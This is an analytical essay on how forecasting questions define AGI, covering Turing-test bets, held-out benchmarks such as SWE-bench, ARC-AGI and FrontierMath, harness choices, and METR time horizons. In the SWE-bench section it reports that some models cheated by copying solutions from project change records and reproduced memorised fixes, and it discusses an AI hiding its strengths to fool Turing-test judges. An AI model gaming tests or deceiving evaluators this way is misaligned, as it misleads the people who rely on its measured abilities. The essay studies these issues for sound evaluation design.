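If judges err independently, an AI that each expert identifies 60% of the time would very probably pass at least once in five attempts, even though it is plainly distinguishable from a person. But experts who all know the same trick would tend to succeed or fail together, and an AI with one glaring weakness would then fail every time.

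The number of human participants also matters. With only one, a judge's vote counts only if the judge rates the AI above that person, which a perfect imitator would achieve half the time. This lowers its chance of passing with ten judges from 99.8% to 62%. The question permits any format, so the organisers' choice could decide whether an AI near the passing threshold succeeds.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

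A similar bet dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Kapor explained in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that, to pass, the computer would have to communicate through text at least as competently as a person.

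The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out, call for three judges, three human participants and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. Here the two hours do apply to every pairing. Candidates may invent life histories. Afterwards the computer must do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
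- achieve a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three human participants, where each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The second condition is stringent. For a perfect imitator every ranking is a matter of chance, and its three ranks have a median of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10, 22, 22 and 10 in 64. It always satisfies the condition with a median of 3 or 4 and never with a median of 1. With a median of 2 it needs a lucky pattern among the others, which adds 4 cases in 64. That gives

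(22 + 10 + 4) / 64 = 56%.

If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, any computer that meets the ranking condition also meets the first condition, so the computer's chance of passing a trial is 56%.

Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass. In a three-trial session, a perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of succeeding if one pass is enough, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. The committee that runs the test, which has one member for each side and a neutral third, will presumably have to decide how many passes are required.

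The bet has a stricter voting rule than question 11861 but less demanding judges, so neither test is stricter in every respect. The committee chooses the bet's judges as it sees fit, and they need no expertise in AI.

The bet has one practical advantage over both Metaculus questions because its final session is set for 2029, and if no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins. Questions 5121 and 11861 depend on somebody deciding to organise and pay for an expensive test. Barnett also wrote the Metaculus question on the wager, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which had drawn 525 forecasters by October 2025, with a combined forecast of 85%.

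Manifold's "High Quality Turing Test" market, *AGI When?*, cites Barnett's 2022 question and the wager as sources of possible criteria but doesn't choose between them. It resolves to the year in which an AI system *exists* that can pass such a test. Taken literally, this wording doesn't require anyone to hold the test, so the market can resolve without a demonstration, but someone would then have to decide whether an AI would have passed a test it never took. About 1,100 people have traded on it, and Manifold uses it for the large AGI clock on its AI page.

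### What Turing tests have found so far

GPT-4.5 usually passed for human in a March 2025 study by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, later published in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then said which was the person. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, the participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from the survey platform Prolific, and the conversations lasted five minutes.

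The researchers tested two large language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two prompts. One told the model only that it was in a Turing test. The other gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. With the character, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa 56%. Without it, those rates fell to 36% and 38%. The researchers also tested two weaker systems as baselines. Judges chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23%.

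A result of 73% with one human participant would comfortably pass the voting rule of question 11861. The conversations fail its other conditions, because they were 1/24 of the required length and the judges were students and paid volunteers. The models also depended on a human-written character, which none of the Turing-test criteria discussed here forbids. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what appearing human would take.

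A longer version followed, with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per conversation. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Comparing GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations, because these are different models. LLaMa took part in both versions and scored 56% in each, so tripling the conversation length gave judges no visible advantage, at least for that model, though a two-hour conversation would be eight times as long again.

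*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish experiment from September 2026 that tried to make imitation harder through language and culture. The researchers predicted in a preregistered plan that Finnish judges would identify the model more often than chance. In 36 games, 17 final judgements were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The share of correct judgements minus the share of wrong ones was 0.03, where zero means guessing.

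Judges also recorded 178 assessments during the games. Of these, 24% were undecided, compared with 8% of final judgements, but the final judgements were hardly more accurate. There were only 36 games, and among the 33 judges who decided, the true rate of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. The results therefore don't rule out that judges can do noticeably better than chance.

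In the San Diego experiments, most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informal directness as signs of a person. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which isn't the problem-solving intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. Students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about the campus they shared with the human they were talking to, though such questions test local knowledge rather than intelligence.

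Those findings are evidence against short tests with untrained judges. They are much weaker evidence about question 11861, whose judges would know which tasks current models fail and have time to set them. Dolan notes that future research might test whether computer scientists do better as judges. No experiment has yet shown whether a 2026 model could pass the test in question 11861.

### Judges who look for the weakest skill

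Forecasters disagree about whether an AI system would first pass an expert conversation test at around the time AGI arrives. An AI system's abilities are uneven, and a judge who knows this will test whatever the system does worst. To pass, the system has to match people in its weakest area, and by then it may have been far better than them at everything else for years. On this view, a pass would mark the arrival of something closer to superintelligence, and a forecast of the date of that pass would be too late as a forecast of AGI.

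A small model shows how much the judge matters. Suppose there are 100 kinds of question that people answer convincingly, and an AI gives itself away on three of them. A judge who asks ten kinds at random finds at least one of the three with probability

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 27%.

A judge with time to ask sixty kinds of question has a 94% chance of finding at least one of the three gaps. An expert who already knows one of them needs only one question. The same AI could therefore do well for five minutes against a casual judge but have no chance of passing a long test with an informed one. If the gaps close one at a time, the AI will pass on the date the last one closes.

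A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, argues that people might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after AI has transformed the economy or become capable of taking over the world. A test that requires the two to be indistinguishable would therefore be passed too late to warn of either.

The reply is that generality means having no such gaps. If AGI means a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, then a system that fails at something nearly every person can do isn't there yet, however impressive its other abilities. The background to Barnett's question, as Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* quotes it, describes the test as one that should be extremely difficult for an AI without broad abilities. The test is deliberately designed to measure a system's weakest ability, whereas an average, like the 90% on MMLU, lets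 high scores offset low ones.

This reply is right about gaps in ability, where the test is less demanding than the objection suggests. The judge compares the AI with human participants, who have gaps too. Failing to read Sanskrit or prove a theorem won't expose the AI if the humans can't do it either. The AI therefore needs a minimum level of competence in widely shared abilities, not mastery of every field. That minimum is higher because the human participants are AI experts.

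But an AI can also give itself away for reasons other than inability. It may answer too fast, know too much, or refuse a request that a person would laugh off. A system that fails for such reasons may still be general, so its failure would be a false negative. The creator of Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* treats passing a long, informed, adversarial test as necessary for AGI, but would throw out a result in which judges spotted the AI because it was too smart or too fast, or through any other sign unrelated to capability. Barnett's question has no such exception, so its forecast date includes the time needed to make an AI hide its strengths as well as to fix its weaknesses.

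The same creator doesn't consider a pass sufficient, because he can imagine an AI that passes the interviews but can't stay coherent over longer periods. The comment on the Samotsvety post adds that a system might pass and have little economic effect, perhaps because regulation blocks it or because it costs more than the workers it would replace. Regulation and high cost are poor evidence against general intelligence, since a brilliant person can also be too expensive to hire. Incoherence over days or weeks is a real gap, but even a suspicious judge has trouble detecting it in two hours.

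Passing a long, informed, adversarial test therefore seems to be good evidence that a system has few ordinary gaps, but a poor indicator of when AI first becomes powerful. The date of a pass would be more informative if judges had to publish their transcripts and explain each correct identification of an AI. Readers could then tell whether an AI failed because it couldn't follow an argument or because it typed too quickly. Someone would still have to classify the explanations, and judges don't always know what made them suspicious.

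## Held-out tests and rules on how they are run

Question writers who don't want to rely on judges can use a test with fixed answers, like the SAT, MMLU and APPS criteria in Metaculus's two main questions. All three tests are public, and public tests tend to become less informative over time. Models learn their contents, developers adapt to their formats, and faulty items matter more as scores approach the top. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose organisers keep the items from developers and out of training data so that a system can't score well by remembering the answers.

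### How two coding tests went wrong

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability from August 2024, when OpenAI assembled it, until early 2026. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the issue, changes the code, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. Software engineers screened 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

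In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults.

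That puts a ceiling on honest scores. The flawed problems number about 82, and if nobody can solve them from the description, a perfect programmer scores

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The highest achievable score may be a little higher, since OpenAI called some of these problems extremely difficult rather than impossible. But a 90% threshold in a forecasting question would have been nearly impossible to reach through skill alone.

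A model that had memorized solutions could meet a 90% criterion that a perfect programmer without those memories would fail. The projects are public, so models train on their code, fixes and release notes. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three other models for what they had memorized, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't spell out, and the model recalled in its reasoning which software release had introduced it.

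OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later that year audited it too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test). Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

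The best score is suspiciously high for a test with so many broken tasks. Some of these tasks have lax checks that let incomplete fixes pass, but they make up only 4.1% of the test by the agents' count. A model that failed all the other broken tasks would score at most about 77%, so the leading models must have passed some of them. They may have guessed well from the surrounding code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

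### Secret puzzles in a familiar format

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to build a test that nobody can prepare for. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

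ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "private" puzzles for a competition and 120 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models. The second set is semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep any data but concedes that some puzzles may leak over time.

Even without a leak, a model can become familiar with the type of puzzle in a test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved a puzzle given to it as plain lists of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think such training helps models with secret puzzles that resemble the public ones, though they can't tell how much it helps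 or whether any developer did it on purpose.

ARC Prize changed the format completely in the next version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. *Schema* (2026), a paper that uses the games to test an AI system, reports that 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes. If the human baseline is h actions and the AI needs a, it scores (h/a)². *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of 10 human actions against 100 by the AI, which earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight in the overall score. An AI that finishes every level with one and a half times the baseline number of actions scores 44%.

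The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, almost four times the previous record. Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, so Anthropic may have trained it on similar games.

A separate private test partly supports that suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

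### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's results on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. It tested the model with two harnesses, which are the software that controls a model's tools and memory. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory management features. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and cost of each run.

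| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

A question that asked whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3, without a rule about the harness, would have had two answers that day. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

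OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

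Failure under the Standard conditions is weak evidence against general intelligence, although ARC Prize believes, perhaps rightly, that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. People who play the games remember what they were thinking two moves ago, and a system that normally has such a memory is at a disadvantage without it. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter result is probably more relevant to whether a generally intelligent system exists.

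That argument doesn't extend to harnesses with knowledge of the test built in. In a trial with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar game, so the skill came largely from the people who built the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and the cost, but rejects anything custom-made for the benchmark.

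Neither score establishes that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. A 90% threshold could also exclude people. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, because wasted moves lower the score so much.

### What the question has to specify

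Like the harness, the set of test items can decide such a question. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them. Familiarity with the public games may explain the difference, but with so few games it could also be chance.

Specifying a benchmark's version may not be precise enough, because its scoring can also change. At launch, The Decoder described the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median among the players who finished the level. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 15 and an AI 20, the AI scores 25% under the first rule and 56% under the second.

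The question also has to specify who runs the test, since developers and outside testers make different choices. ARC Prize warns that self-reported scores are based on different data and prompts. Reported scores can differ even within one organisation. Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%.

Cost limits have already caused problems. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A version OpenAI later released publicly scored 53%. On a Manifold market about reaching 85%, a trader pointed out that o3 had passed the mark but far exceeded the cost limit. Another Manifold market was about whether the top score on ARC-AGI-2 would reach 50% in 2025, but its rules seemed to count only open-source competition entries that spent at most $50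 on computing. The competition's winner scored 24%. Around the end of the year, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in another company's harness, at $31 per puzzle.

Forecasting questions need a rule on the number of attempts because scores vary from run to run. Suppose a system averages 88%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run has a 9% chance of reaching 90%, but the best of ten has a 62% chance. ARC Prize runs each setting once, but anyone who quotes the best of Astra's six settings is still choosing the highest of six results.

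Question writers often discover these gaps after people have started to bet. The creator of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* did not explain what counted as a "model" until late February 2026, about five weeks before the deadline, when one system had already reached 84.6%. A day later the creator added that general-purpose harnesses were allowed but ones built for ARC-AGI were not. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, did better with its question on the 2025 competition by naming the exact leaderboard column and specifying what would happen if the organisers disqualified an entry or postponed the deadline.

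A weak clause, of the kind someone might have written in April 2026, would be:

> This question resolves Yes if an AI system scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 1 January 2027.

A repaired version is longer:

> This question resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2027, ARC Prize publishes a verified score of at least 90.0% for one AI system on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3, using the games and scoring formula in place on 1 April 2026. ARC Prize must run the test itself, with the harness it uses for all companies and without code execution or web search, at a retail cost of no more than $50,000. Only the first complete run at each reasoning setting counts. A corrected score replaces the original only if ARC Prize makes the correction within 60 days of publishing the original. Otherwise, the question resolves No.

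Astra's September results don't qualify under this clause. A writer who prefers Chollet's line could instead permit "any memory feature that the developer offers to all its customers", and Astra would then pass if its score holds up under the April formula. With either version, forecasters know in advance which event they are predicting. The cost limit needs the same care, because copying ARC Prize's own cap of $10,000 per run would have excluded every run in the table.

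### When the organisers correct the test

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

A correction on that scale can change how a question resolves. Suppose the seven missing problems all had wrong official answers and an AI solves all the others. It would score 43/50, or 86%, on the old set and 100% on the new one. A question with a 90% threshold would resolve No if its text specifies the original set and Yes if it follows the correction.

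Following the correction is usually better, because agreement with a wrong answer key has nothing to do with mathematical ability. But it makes the event easier or harder after people have forecast on it, so question writers should specify from the start that corrections count and whose they will accept. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave the model's Tier 4 score as 98%. It first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, then at 83%, as The Next Web reported from archived copies. A question with an 85% threshold that relied on OpenAI's page could have resolved either way, depending on when someone checked it.

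Errors are harder to find in a held-out test because only the organisers and the people they trust can check the hidden answer key, whereas anyone can read the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and report problems with them.

### How long a secret test lasts

When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, eWeek listed language model scores between 0% and 1.3%. By November, the best competition entry had scored 24% under a strict limit on computing. Late that year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without an added harness. Another Gemini model scored 84.6% in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, 16 months after the test's launch.

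In autumn 2026, a Metaculus question on the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 had a median forecast of 96.5%, with the middle half of the forecast between 94.4% and 98.3%, a range of about four points. OpenAI has said that most evaluations vary by a few points, so the 755 forecasters were largely predicting measurement noise and whether AI systems would solve the last few difficult puzzles.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from below 1% to 62.7% or 99.9% in under six months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score at launch was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI claimed 98% on the corrected set about 14 months later.

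Keeping test items secret makes it much less likely that a high score comes from remembered answers, so these rapid gains are more impressive than the same gains on a public test would be. But secrecy doesn't ensure that the format was unfamiliar or that the test covers enough of what people can do. ARC Prize tries to stay ahead of AI systems by releasing a new version about once a year. That suits researchers, but not a forecasting question that may stay open for decades and can't easily switch tests.

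Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Under this standard, saturating one benchmark wouldn't be enough. But it would be hard to tell when the standard had been met, because someone would have to decide how many people must try to create such a task, and for how long, before their failure counts.

### Tests whose answers don't exist yet

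Forecasting tests keep their answers secret more reliably, because nobody can leak the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February 2026 to measure how well AI systems predict real events. It gives major models the same prompt and ranks their forecasts, runs tournaments for specialised bots, and compares the results with those of its ordinary users and its selected Pro Forecasters. At launch, the Pros were ahead of the AI systems. Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

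On 5 September an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether governments would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

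To do well on questions like these, a system has to find relevant news on unfamiliar subjects, weigh conflicting evidence and judge how sure to be. These questions require a broader range of skills than grid puzzles do, and remembered answers don't help. But this is a single four-month contest, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Developers can also tune a bot to the format by testing it on old questions with only the news from before the outcome, changing its instructions and rerunning it as often as they like.

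Another reason the result is weak evidence of generality is that the bot only produces forecasts. It doesn't have to carry out a project, learn a new kind of task or recover from its own mistakes over several weeks. Most adults would also lose the Cup, so a generally intelligent system could easily fail a criterion that required winning it.

A question could instead require an AI to beat the Pros over several seasons, which would reduce the role of luck. The comparison might still change over time, because human forecasters already use AI for their research. Metaculus says that FutureEval can avoid saturation by adding harder questions, but some events are close to unpredictable for anyone. Once the leading systems approach the limit of what can be predicted, even large differences in ability may hardly affect their scores.

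## Criteria based on work and autonomy

A model with a perfect exam score may still be little use to an employer if it can't learn what a manager wants or find the right files. Some question writers have therefore dropped exams and now ask when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

Forecasters were already using a work-based criterion in 2023, when *AI Timelines* compared three researchers' forecasts of when AI could do 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave 40. Because all three answered the same question, their tenfold disagreement was about AI itself and not about the meaning of "AGI".

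### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the term "drop-in remote worker" in a 2024 essay. In a passage quoted by Khoja in *AI and Its Consequences*, Aschenbrenner imagines an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new employee, messages colleagues and uses the company's software. It can independently complete a big project that would take a person weeks.

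A Manifold user called dreev built an AGI market on this idea in early 2025, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* (earlier titled *In what year will we have AGI?*). Unlike Metaculus's stricter questions, it was a response to AI systems passing old tests. In the introduction, dreev writes that AI keeps gaining abilities he once thought would require AGI, such as solving FrontierMath problems and explaining jokes, and that he wants a market that won't resolve Yes "on a technicality". His FAQ sets these rules:

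- The AI has to match people mentally. Physical skills don't matter.
- It needn't be available to the public, but dreev won't simply take a developer's word for it and will lean towards disbelief.
- An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count.
- An AI that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, can count if it would commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring someone.
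- AGI doesn't have to turn the world upside down.

The FAQ at first required AGI to pass Barnett's kind of Turing test, but by October 2025 its answer to whether passing counted was "Not necessarily". Traders had argued in the comments that an honest AI would fail because it would admit to being an AI. dreev suggested having the human participants pretend to be AIs too, but he accepted that most traders wanted the test to be neither necessary nor sufficient. He still doubted that passing would show an AI could stay coherent for weeks.

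This change removes a source of false negatives, but it also removes the only part of the definition that anyone could have tested in an afternoon. A judgement about hiring replaces it. In a later comment, dreev proposed that AGI exists when anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer an AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons to prefer a person. An employer could then do better than the AI only by paying a very high price for an exceptional worker, or by saving money on someone barely literate.

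dreev hasn't decided how much of the remote workforce the criterion must cover. AI might first replace the cheapest and least skilled workers, so he suggested using a typical college-educated native speaker from a rich country as the standard. A trader offered a more detailed list, drafted by Anthropic's Claude 3.7, that included a 90% success rate on assigned tasks in at least three kinds of office work. dreev preferred something simpler and later suggested the levels "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" from a Google DeepMind paper, but didn't choose one. The October 2025 copy still included an instruction not to trade until the definition was finished, though some people already had. The following month, Manifold's moderators made the market the baseline for *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and other markets that had lost their creator.

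Even a finished version might not test whether a system can learn. On the Manifold market about AGI before 2026, whose text requires a system to learn quickly and from experience, one trader argued that an AI could replace a programmer on a single codebase without doing either. Another replied that a system able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of all remote jobs would very likely have to learn as it went. The reply seems right for a high percentage, because new employees learn much of what they need after they start, but it doesn't help a question that never states the percentage. The first trader also pointed out that counting jobs could turn the question into one about logistics. Asking which jobs AI *could* do would avoid this, but the second trader conceded that it is harder to judge.

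Secrecy makes the judgement harder still. Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* counts a system that a company uses only internally, which is reasonable because intelligence doesn't depend on a public release. But outsiders couldn't watch it at work, so the answer could depend on leaks or on the company's own account, which would be suspect under the rules of dreev's market.

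### A job designed by the judge

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that could be run in practice. The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls with ongoing feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

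Ng criticized the Loebner Prize for rewarding programs that imitated human typing errors, which he thinks may have mattered more to the judges than intelligence did. He also objected to benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly, and each benchmark covers only a small part of intelligence. In his test, neither the AI nor the human knows the job in advance. The training period also addresses the objection about learning, since the subject has to learn an unfamiliar job.

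Before a forecasting platform could use the test, somebody would have to decide how many jobs an AI must do. Suppose an AI can match a skilled person in 80 of the 100 jobs a judge might choose. It has an 80% chance of passing with one randomly chosen job, but only a 33% chance if it must do all five of five randomly chosen jobs (0.8⁵). A company that could enter repeatedly and needed only one success would soon pass the one-job version. Ng also doesn't specify who grades the work or how close to a professional's standard it must be. Such gaps are ordinary in a newsletter proposal, and an organiser could fill them. It would be harder to avoid the days of a judge's and a professional's time that each trial takes.

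He expects current systems to fail and thinks that would be good, because it would weaken claims that AGI is a few quarters away. A test that every system fails is also useful to forecasters, as long as somebody keeps running it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the most widely cited measure of how much work AI can do unaided, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also found that the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

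The name "time horizon" misleads people because the time is how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can run. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

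METR calculates a horizon in four steps.

1. It assembles about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A computer can score each one as a pass or a fail.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
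3. It has the AI attempt each task several times.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve. With t for the length of the task, it comes to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which means that each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount, 2^β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

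horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. If two models both have a 50% horizon of eight hours, the one with a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 8 × 1/4, or two hours, while the one with a β of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 8 × (1/4)², or 30 minutes.

| Length of task | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
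| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

Most employers would prefer the first model because the second fails one in five half-hour tasks, but the two would count as equal in a question about 50% horizons.

The choice of success rate can move a forecast by more than a year. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, give a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If that gap stays the same and horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given threshold more than 13 months after the 50% horizon does.

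### Why a horizon threshold can have several answers

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lets traders bet on whether METR's 50% horizon will exceed 10, 20 and 40 hours during the year. In a copy from February 2026, traders put the chances at 98.8%, 90% and 72%. They also gave a 72% chance that the market's creator would still consider the measure important.

Opus 4.6 exceeded the 10-hour option's threshold, but that result depended on five or six tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, the model's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

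METR made a mistake in fitting its curves that inflated the 50% time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 fell from above 12 hours in February to one minute below 12 hours. A question with a 12-hour threshold would have needed a rule on whether later corrections count.

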